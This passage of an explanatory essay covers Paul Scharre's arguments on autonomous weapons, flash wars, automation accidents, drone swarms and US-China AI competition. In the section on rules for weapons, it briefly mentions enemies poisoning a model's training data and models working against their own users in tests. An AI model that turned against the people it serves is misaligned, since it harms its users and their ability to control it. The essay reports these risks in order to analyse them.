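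Scharre himself limits the analogy. In the 2018 talk he said that a flash war between physical machines was "probably not that plausible", because ships and aircraft take time to move and people could begin to react. He thought cyberspace was entirely different, since programs can interact in milliseconds. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, he estimated that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of missiles several hours, and a ground invasion at least days. He thought something like hyperwar was 30 or 40 years away, but that cyberwar would change much sooner. He also said that progress in AI keeps surprising him, so the date deserves little confidence.

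A literal flash war is therefore mainly a danger in computer networks. Elsewhere the risk is a very fast war, in which a government has a few hours to work out what its own machines and the enemy's are doing. Such a war would still be hard to control, but the opposing governments would have time to contact each other.

### Accidents

A flash war takes two sides, but an automated weapon can kill the wrong people even when no enemy is involved. Scharre's main example is the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. In each case the system had reported an incoming missile where there was only a friendly aircraft. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, US Army researcher John Hawley uses the shootings to warn forces that are buying more automated weapons.

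Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that people were in the loop both times, but that automation was part of the reason they didn't properly understand what the system was doing. After the second shooting, the military effectively took the Patriot out of action for the rest of the invasion. Scharre calls this loss of trust even more catastrophic than the shootings. That is a harsh judgment given that three people died, but an army does lose the use of a weapon when it no longer trusts it enough to switch it on.

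*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces such accidents back to the way the armed forces buy and develop software. Another of its cases is the destroyer John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew. Investigators later found problems with the navigation software, and the Navy complained in its own review that designers tend to add automation without considering operators who trained on older equipment. On this view, training supervisors better, the usual remedy, comes too late because the trouble began when engineers designed the controls.

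A flaw in software is also worse than one person's mistake because every copy has it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) imagines a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type do the same. Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think* quotes his warning of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

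Suppose 100 soldiers each have a 1% chance of misreading a certain situation. On average one of them gets it wrong, and if their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 do is practically zero. Now suppose 100 weapons run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that the program has a flaw this situation will expose. The average is still one error, but there is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1% chance that every weapon attacks the wrong target. Real soldiers share training and orders, so their errors aren't fully independent, but soldiers have much less in common than copies of a program do. An enemy who discovers what triggers the flaw can also trigger it on purpose.

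Testing ought to catch such flaws, but a program in a hurry may skip tests. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous loss of lift. The same loss of lift caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Scharre worries that armed forces will also cut back on testing AI if they believe a rival is about to field it first.

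An accident could also worsen a crisis. If a drone fires on a ship, the ship's government may not know whether the attack was intentional, and its public may demand revenge. But Scharre concedes that there are no real historical examples of an accidental war. He doubts that a collision between drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were already looking for an excuse.

### Petrov's false alarm

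*Army of None* opens with a case in which a person prevented a possible nuclear war. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide what to tell his superiors. He knew the system was new and might have faults. He also thought that a real surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar operators told him they saw nothing. He put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

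Scharre asks what a machine would have done in Petrov's place, and answers that it would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do, without understanding the consequences. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because engineers could have programmed one of Petrov's checks, the call to the radar operators. American early warning already looks for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor. Petrov's suspicion of a new system and his judgment that five missiles made no strategic sense would be harder to program in advance. But one man making the right call at even odds doesn't prove that people are reliable, since another officer might have passed the warning on.

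Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a modern language model might know enough about nuclear strategy to reason as Petrov did. Scharre agreed that it might, but asked how anyone would know it would do so reliably. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no data on surprise nuclear attacks and no way to measure how well a system predicts one. This is a better argument than the one in the book, because it doesn't depend on machines staying as rigid as they were in 1983. Scharre would rather train an AI to argue that an alarm is false, which would give the officer more to check and leave the decision with him.

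### The case for letting machines set the pace

David Petraeus, a retired US general and former head of the CIA, and his co-author Flanagan think that militaries that let people set the pace of fighting will lose wars. Their article *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026) draws on the war in Ukraine, where operators launch drones knowing that jamming may cut the link within minutes. They expect whole formations of machines to coordinate and attack without a link, and write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

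They would keep people in command. A commander would set the limits before launch, including the area, the time, the permitted targets and the conditions for calling off the attack. He might let the machines strike armored vehicles in a certain corridor but require a person's confirmation within 500 meters of a hospital or school. People would also decide whether to escalate.

Petraeus and Flanagan are more confident in the forecast than their evidence justifies. They describe a Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 that used only uncrewed systems in its first stage, but people controlled those systems throughout, watching shared video and timing their moves by hand. Only thousands of drones could find and strike targets without continuous control, among millions that people steered. Petraeus and Flanagan also admit that two automated forces could escalate within minutes to a level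 that no commander had authorized. If so, the fighting may escalate before leaders who have kept that decision for themselves can make it.

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has gone further. The law and national security site Lawfare quotes him as saying that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" between people and machines.

Scharre accepts more of this than his warnings might suggest. He told Rodriguez that a swarm attacking radars under heavy jamming may have to choose its own targets, because there's no good way to keep a person involved. He doesn't extend this to controlling escalation, because he isn't sure that a machine can work with an order as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", as an officer can. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, which came out a week before the Petraeus article, he denies that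 ethics or policy is slowing the Pentagon down. He blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change. If he is right, removing the rules would save little time, but this doesn't answer the narrower point that a person's approval takes seconds a crew may not have.

### Rules for weapons and for states

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the safeguards on the company's models prompted Scharre's March article. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned of mass surveillance as well as autonomous weapons. Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but he thinks the dispute raises the larger question of how people will control a war at machine speed. His list of dangers updates the example of the hijacked swarm. An enemy could corrupt the data from which a model learns, or plant false information where the model will find it. Even without an intruder,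 a model might work against its own users, as some have done in tests.

A country could adopt some of his remedies on its own. He wants thorough testing under realistic conditions and "human circuit breakers", which would limit how much a weapon can do before a person must act to let it continue. Two cyberattacks suggest that built-in limits help. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had spread to computers in 150 countries by 2010, but its safeguards kept it from doing damage there. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards, and in 2017 it spread beyond Ukraine and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide. A country at war may still hesitate to limit its own weapons if its enemy has not done the same.

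Scharre also proposes that states agree on how their autonomous vehicles should behave in peacetime. His model is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to keep their ships and aircraft out of dangerous encounters. The new agreement would be meant to prevent accidental clashes between countries that don't want a war. He doesn't expect it to hold in wartime.

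Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, because no major military power supports one. United Nations talks work by consensus, and by his count in 2018 they had met for about five weeks in five years. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people seems more achievable to him, since armies need those less than weapons that attack radars or tanks. It would also protect people better, because "you can't stop being a person", whereas a soldier can climb out of a tank and run away.

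Rivals may even share safety technology. In a podcast for the Carnegie Council, Scharre recalled that the United States gave competitors its permissive action links because it did not want a rogue Soviet officer to use a nuclear weapon. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorization.

Scharre most wants a rule that people keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this, and Britain and France have made similar statements. Scharre would like Russia to join them, and all five governments to spell out what the promise permits. Compliance would be harder to verify than the number of missile silos, because inspectors can't easily check who or what makes a decision inside a secret command system. He thinks the promise is worth having anyway, because a government that considers automated launch foolish has reason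 to avoid it whatever its rivals do. This reasoning doesn't apply to conventional weapons, where a government may well believe that the faster side will win.

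## What decides who gains a military lead from AI?

In the War on the Rocks essays, Scharre put more weight on having large numbers of machines and being willing to reorganize around them than on speed, which armies also hope to gain from AI. By 2023 he had added data, computer chips and skilled people, but he still thought using a technology well matters more than having it first.

### The case for numbers

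*Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (Scharre, 2015) begins with the Second World War. By 1944 the Allies were building more than 51,000 tanks a year to Germany's 17,800, and 167,000 aircraft to fewer than 68,000 for the whole Axis. Many German machines were better, but Germany had too few. The Cold War offset strategies relied on quality instead, and that worked against Iraq in 1991, when only one side had guided weapons in quantity. Scharre worries about an enemy who has them too, because the Pentagon is buying fewer, more expensive ships and aircraft, so the enemy can aim more missiles at each one.

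Even missile defenses that work may not help for long. Their lasting value depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an attack with the cost of stopping it. If an interceptor costs more than the missile it destroys, the attacker can keep buying missiles until the defender can't afford enough interceptors.

Robots could reverse the trend toward fewer, more expensive machines because nobody dies when one is destroyed. Engineers can leave out the armor and build many cheap vehicles. The enemy then has to use ammunition on more targets, and each hit removes only a small part of the force. A large attack can also overwhelm defenses, since a gun points in one direction at a time and a laser usually needs several seconds per target. For example, a laser with a range of two kilometers would have 72 seconds to fire at drones approaching at 100 kilometers an hour. If it needed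 five seconds to destroy each one, it could stop only 14 before the others reached it.

Scharre thought the Army could start by turning vehicles it already owned into robots. It had thousands of Humvees and M113 troop carriers with too little armor to carry soldiers into battle, and a kit to convert one could cost tens of thousands of dollars. These robots could lead an advance and make the enemy reveal its position. He still wanted some expensive machines, because cheap ones can't do every job.

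### The Taiwan sum

Scharre's most detailed calculation is in his War on the Rocks reply to Mike Pietrucha. A 2009 RAND study had found that Chinese missiles could wreck the American air bases nearest Taiwan, so he asked what it would take to keep 16 fighters over the island around the clock, flying from Guam. The flight takes more than three and a half hours each way, which takes up 90% of a pilot's eight-hour sortie. An uninhabited fighter could refuel in the air and stay up longer, so he assumed 16-hour sorties.

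| | Crewed fighter | Uninhabited fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Length of sortie | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Time in transit | 7.2 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Time over Taiwan | 0.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Aircraft in the air to keep 16 over Taiwan | 160 | 29 |
| Sorties needed each day | 480 | 44 |
| Fleet, according to Scharre | More than 500 | Fewer than 70 |

If each crewed fighter flies once a day, the fleet needs 480 aircraft, close to Scharre's figure. The uninhabited fleet would need only 44 on the same basis, so his figure leaves some room for repairs. But longer flights also cause more wear. If mechanics could keep each uninhabited fighter flying for an average of only eight hours a day, the same as the crewed ones, the fleet would need about 87 aircraft. The saving would still be very large. Scharre puts it at more than $50 billion if both kinds cost as much as an F-35, which implies about $116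 million per aircraft.

The calculation assumes that the uninhabited fighter can do a crewed fighter's job once it arrives, which Pietrucha denied. It also assumes that the tankers and the base on Guam survive. An aircraft that has fired all its missiles has to go home, even if it has the endurance to stay. For these reasons, the calculation fits patrols better than battles.

It is also hard to reconcile with Scharre's argument for large numbers. His 70 fighters are neither cheap nor expendable, and they save money because there are so few. Losing ten would remove a seventh of the fleet, which is the weakness he wanted swarms to fix.

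### Can cheap guns beat a swarm?

Shmuel (2018), an analyst at Israel's Dado Center, argues in *The Coming Swarm Might Be Dead on Arrival* that swarms seem cost-effective only if the defender shoots at them with expensive missiles. Small drones are slow, fragile and low-flying, like early airplanes, which armies already know how to shoot down with guns. Modern sensors and computers can aim a simple shell at a drone several kilometers away. Shmuel prices a suitable shell at $3,000 and assumes it would destroy any drone within 50 meters of the burst. Military drones cost $28,000 or more, and making them faster, tougher or longer-ranged would raise the price enough to make a swarm unaffordable.

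Scharre replied in a Twitter thread, which The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018) reproduces. He called the point about vulnerability "100% correct" but said robots don't have to survive, because they can be cheap enough to lose and numerous enough to overwhelm the defense.

That answers only half of the objection. A drone is worth losing if it costs less than the ammunition that destroys it, or if enough others get through. At Shmuel's prices, a defender could fire nine shells at each drone and still spend less than the attacker. But Scharre had pointed out in "Counter-Swarm" that anyone could spend a few hundred dollars on a drone that follows GPS waypoints. A $3,000 shell would have to destroy six $500 drones to break even. Scharre and Shmuel were pricing different drones, and Shmuel's argument is stronger against those that must fly far or carry a heavy warhead.

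Their arguments also overlap more than their titles suggest. Scharre had already recommended machine guns as a cheap defense, if radar could track such small targets. He also suggested lasers, electromagnetic guns, a second swarm, and microwaves that could disable many drones at once. A defender could instead jam the swarm's communications so that its drones stop cooperating, or lure it into a trap, as Native American hunters drove buffalo herds over cliffs.

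Since then, cheap attacking weapons have had some striking successes in war. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said that Ukraine had largely neutralized Russia's Black Sea fleet by spending a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats, which sank or damaged several warships worth hundreds of millions.

In the Middle East, American forces stopped most of the drones that Iranian-backed groups sent against them from October 2023. Many attacks involved only one or two drones or missiles, but *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report from Scharre's think tank, CNAS, finds that together they injured troops and depleted the stock of interceptors. In June 2025 the Pentagon diverted anti-drone rockets meant for Ukraine to its own forces in the region. The report recommends buying more guns and cheap guided rockets now, and developing microwave weapons as the best defense against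 swarms. It warns that without such defenses the United States could lose a war over Taiwan.

Running out of missiles matters more than the price of each one. Firing a million-dollar missile at a thousand-dollar drone is sensible if the drone would otherwise hit a warship, but it becomes a problem when the ship has no missile left for the next drone.

Scharre told Rodriguez that the drones in Ukraine did not really cooperate with one another, so the war has not yet tested a true swarm. Large numbers of drones also have not given either army a clear lead on land. Both sides have drones overhead, so each can see the other massing troops for an attack, which helps keep the front lines still.

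### One aircraft, two services

Large numbers of robots help an armed force only if it wants to use them. Scharre (2014), in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution*, thought the biggest threat to the American lead was the Pentagon's culture and bureaucracy. At the time, the Pentagon spent only one in every 20 of its research, development and procurement dollars on uninhabited systems.

Scharre's best evidence is a comparison between the Air Force's Predator and the Army's Gray Eagle, two drones with the same underlying technology. An Air Force officer in a flight suit flew the Predator with a joystick from a mock cockpit in the United States. An enlisted soldier directed the Gray Eagle from a console, and the aircraft took off and landed by itself. But the Army sent its operators to the war zone, so it needed about two more operators at home for each one deployed.

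The Army and the Air Force each resisted a change that could have given them more drone flying time. An internal Army study in 2011 confirmed that remote operation was more efficient, and Scharre suggested that soldiers between deployments could fly extra missions from home. The Army didn't do it. The Air Force already flew remotely but disliked letting one person control several aircraft. In 2010 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, directed nearly $50 million toward better controls for this, and Scharre says the Air Force failed to comply. The Army was about to introduce a control station that let one operator handle two drones.

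Scharre attributes the difference to identity. Soldiers see themselves as people who deploy to war, and Air Force leaders see themselves as people who fly. Both resist evidence that threatens this self-image, as cavalrymen once resisted tanks. Air Force officers also had career reasons to avoid working on drones. *Do Drones Have a Future?*, also from 2014, reports that for three of the last four colonels in charge of the Air Force's drone requirements, the job was their final post.

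The comparison is persuasive because the technology was the same, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from pride and how much from self-interest. The Army also feared that if it flew drones as the Air Force did, the Air Force would take them over. Scharre thought this fear was reasonable because the Air Force had just cut its own drone fleet.

The Air Force has changed a good deal since 2014, when uncrewed combat aircraft kept falling off its list of priorities. Its first uncrewed wingmen are now in production. But a wingman that takes direction from a fighter pilot is the kind of combat drone that least threatens pilots' role, so buying them doesn't prove that the culture has changed.

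Progress elsewhere has been slower. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, Scharre said in 2023 that naval aviators had been "very effective in strangling" the Navy's drones. He also described a machine-learning startup that had to hire a compliance officer before it could hire more engineers, and later sold itself to General Dynamics, which could afford the paperwork. In 2025 CNAS found that the Pentagon had been buying drone defenses for nearly a decade, but with too little urgency and on too small a scale.

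### Data, chips, talent and institutions

*Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) extends the argument from armed services to whole countries. Scharre thinks national power in AI depends on data, computing power, talent and institutions. He leaves out algorithms because they spread too quickly for anyone to keep an advantage in them.

In his Council on Foreign Relations interview, Scharre disagreed with the many people in Washington who assumed that China would have an advantage in data because it has more people and less privacy. Facebook and YouTube each had more than two billion users worldwide, while China's WeChat had 1.2 billion. The Chinese government also limits what private companies can collect, partly because it doesn't want them to have the same surveillance powers it has. Data for one purpose is often useless for another; pictures of Chinese faces, for example, won't help train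 a program to fly a fighter jet.

Scharre thought the United States had a commanding lead in compute. Factories in Taiwan made 90% of the world's most advanced chips, but they relied on American technology, so Washington could restrict sales to China, as it did in October 2022. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands also controlled 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment. He considered the limits on equipment almost more important than those on chips, because they would stop China from making its own chips.

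The US advantage in talent came from immigration. More than half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and 90% of those who earned doctorates there stayed. With 330 million people, the United States can't train as many engineers as China, which has 1.4 billion, but it can recruit from the whole world.

Institutions turn data, computing power and talent into something useful. Scharre's example is the aircraft carrier. Between the world wars, Britain had the same technology as the United States and Japan but fell behind because of quarrels inside its armed forces.

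### How the American lead has held up

The lead in compute has been hard to use consistently. The Trump administration stopped AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to meet the export limits, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). It later approved sales of the more powerful H200, but by July 2026 exports had been "minimal", a senior Commerce Department official told Congress, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

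Chinese companies also got around the controls by renting chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to stop this with a rule that requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule also restricts sales to outside companies' data centers in countries under an arms embargo, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Commerce normally drafts such rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. A former State Department official, quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end. An advantage in chips therefore depends on how well institutions enforce the controls.

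In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Scharre said that without the hardware China "simply can't compete" in the most advanced AI. This claim was too strong. He said in the same interview that Chinese labs were in many cases only a few months behind, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind. The controls may have failed to widen the gap, or they may have kept China from closing it. We can't tell which from the size of the gap alone.

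Scharre was right that algorithms spread. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model. Rivals only had to know that the approach worked to see where to put their effort. Companies can also copy a model by training another on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation makes a lead in compute less valuable because the follower can skip some of the expensive research, though it still needs chips to run the copy for many users.

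The evidence on talent is thinner. The think tank CEPA reports that the American private sector has twice as many AI researchers, but warns that people can find statistics to support any story about the AI race. By October 2025, Scharre thought American immigration policy was putting the advantage at risk, as he told 80,000 Hours.

In the same interview he argued that a small lead in models hardly matters to an army. Suppose American labs are a year ahead of Chinese ones, but the American military takes five years to adopt what its country's labs produce and the Chinese military takes three. China would then have the better AI in the field. Scharre thought neither country had a clear advantage in adoption. Authoritarian governments can move faster, but they persist with their leaders' mistakes, as China did with its "zero COVID" policy.

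The argument is weaker where adoption is quick. A program that finds flaws in computer networks could be useful within days, so a few months' lead might matter a lot in cyberwar. A lead could also grow if AI systems speed up AI research. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would last, because shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader and rivals would soon have self-improving systems too. They could be wrong if the leader's gains came fast enough.

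### Rivalry without an arms race

Scharre denies that military competition in AI is an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* he uses a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, which requires two or more rivals to increase military spending at abnormal rates. Defense budgets normally grow by 4 or 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 25%. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. AI is also not a weapon, and Scharre compares it to electricity, which both armies and civilians use.

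Scharre's test is a poor one for a new technology because it measures total spending. If the Pentagon had doubled that $5 billion every year and changed nothing else, its budget wouldn't have grown by more than 10% in a single year until the fifth year, when AI spending would have reached $160 billion. Scharre is right that spending 0.7% of the budget on AI was not an arms race, but his test would detect one very late.

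Scharre still fears that rivalry will make armed forces cut corners on safety. They already accept many accidents, which caused almost 32% of deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020. A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 took 25 years to go from concept to first operational use, yet the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight.

Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations a story that shows what a rushed test could miss. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent a week training a program to detect people by showing it Marines walking around. They then asked the Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, one hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. If the engineers had tested the program only on people walking normally, it might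 have looked ready for combat use.

Scharre has less evidence that rivalry makes armies rush. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, whose manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. The Osprey shows that budget pressure alone can cause a rush, though fear of China would plausibly add to that pressure. Besides better testing, Scharre wants governments to show one another that they take safety seriously and to stop talking about an arms race, since such talk could itself encourage shortcuts.

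Arbel and Tokson go further and reject the idea of a race, because AI, unlike the space race, has no finish line and a leader's discoveries soon help its rivals. They think politicians use talk of a race to avoid weighing the costs and benefits of regulating AI, which they would do for drugs or cars. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but only in the way that a lead in any other industry is. Scharre shares their worry about safety, but he also compares AI to the industrial revolution, in which nations "rose and fell" according to how fast they industrialized, which makes it easier to argue for speed whatever the risks.

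Their case is weakest on hardware. They concede that a few countries have kept their lead in chipmaking equipment and stealth aircraft for decades, because factories and practical know-how are harder to copy than software. This supports Scharre's emphasis on compute. Even in a competition with no end point, a temporary lead can matter if a war starts while it lasts. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Xi Jinping might invade Taiwan if he believed China's technology could keep the United States away. Xi could be wrong about who was ahead, because governments can count each other's ships and tanks but have no good way to compare the software of two swarms before they fight.
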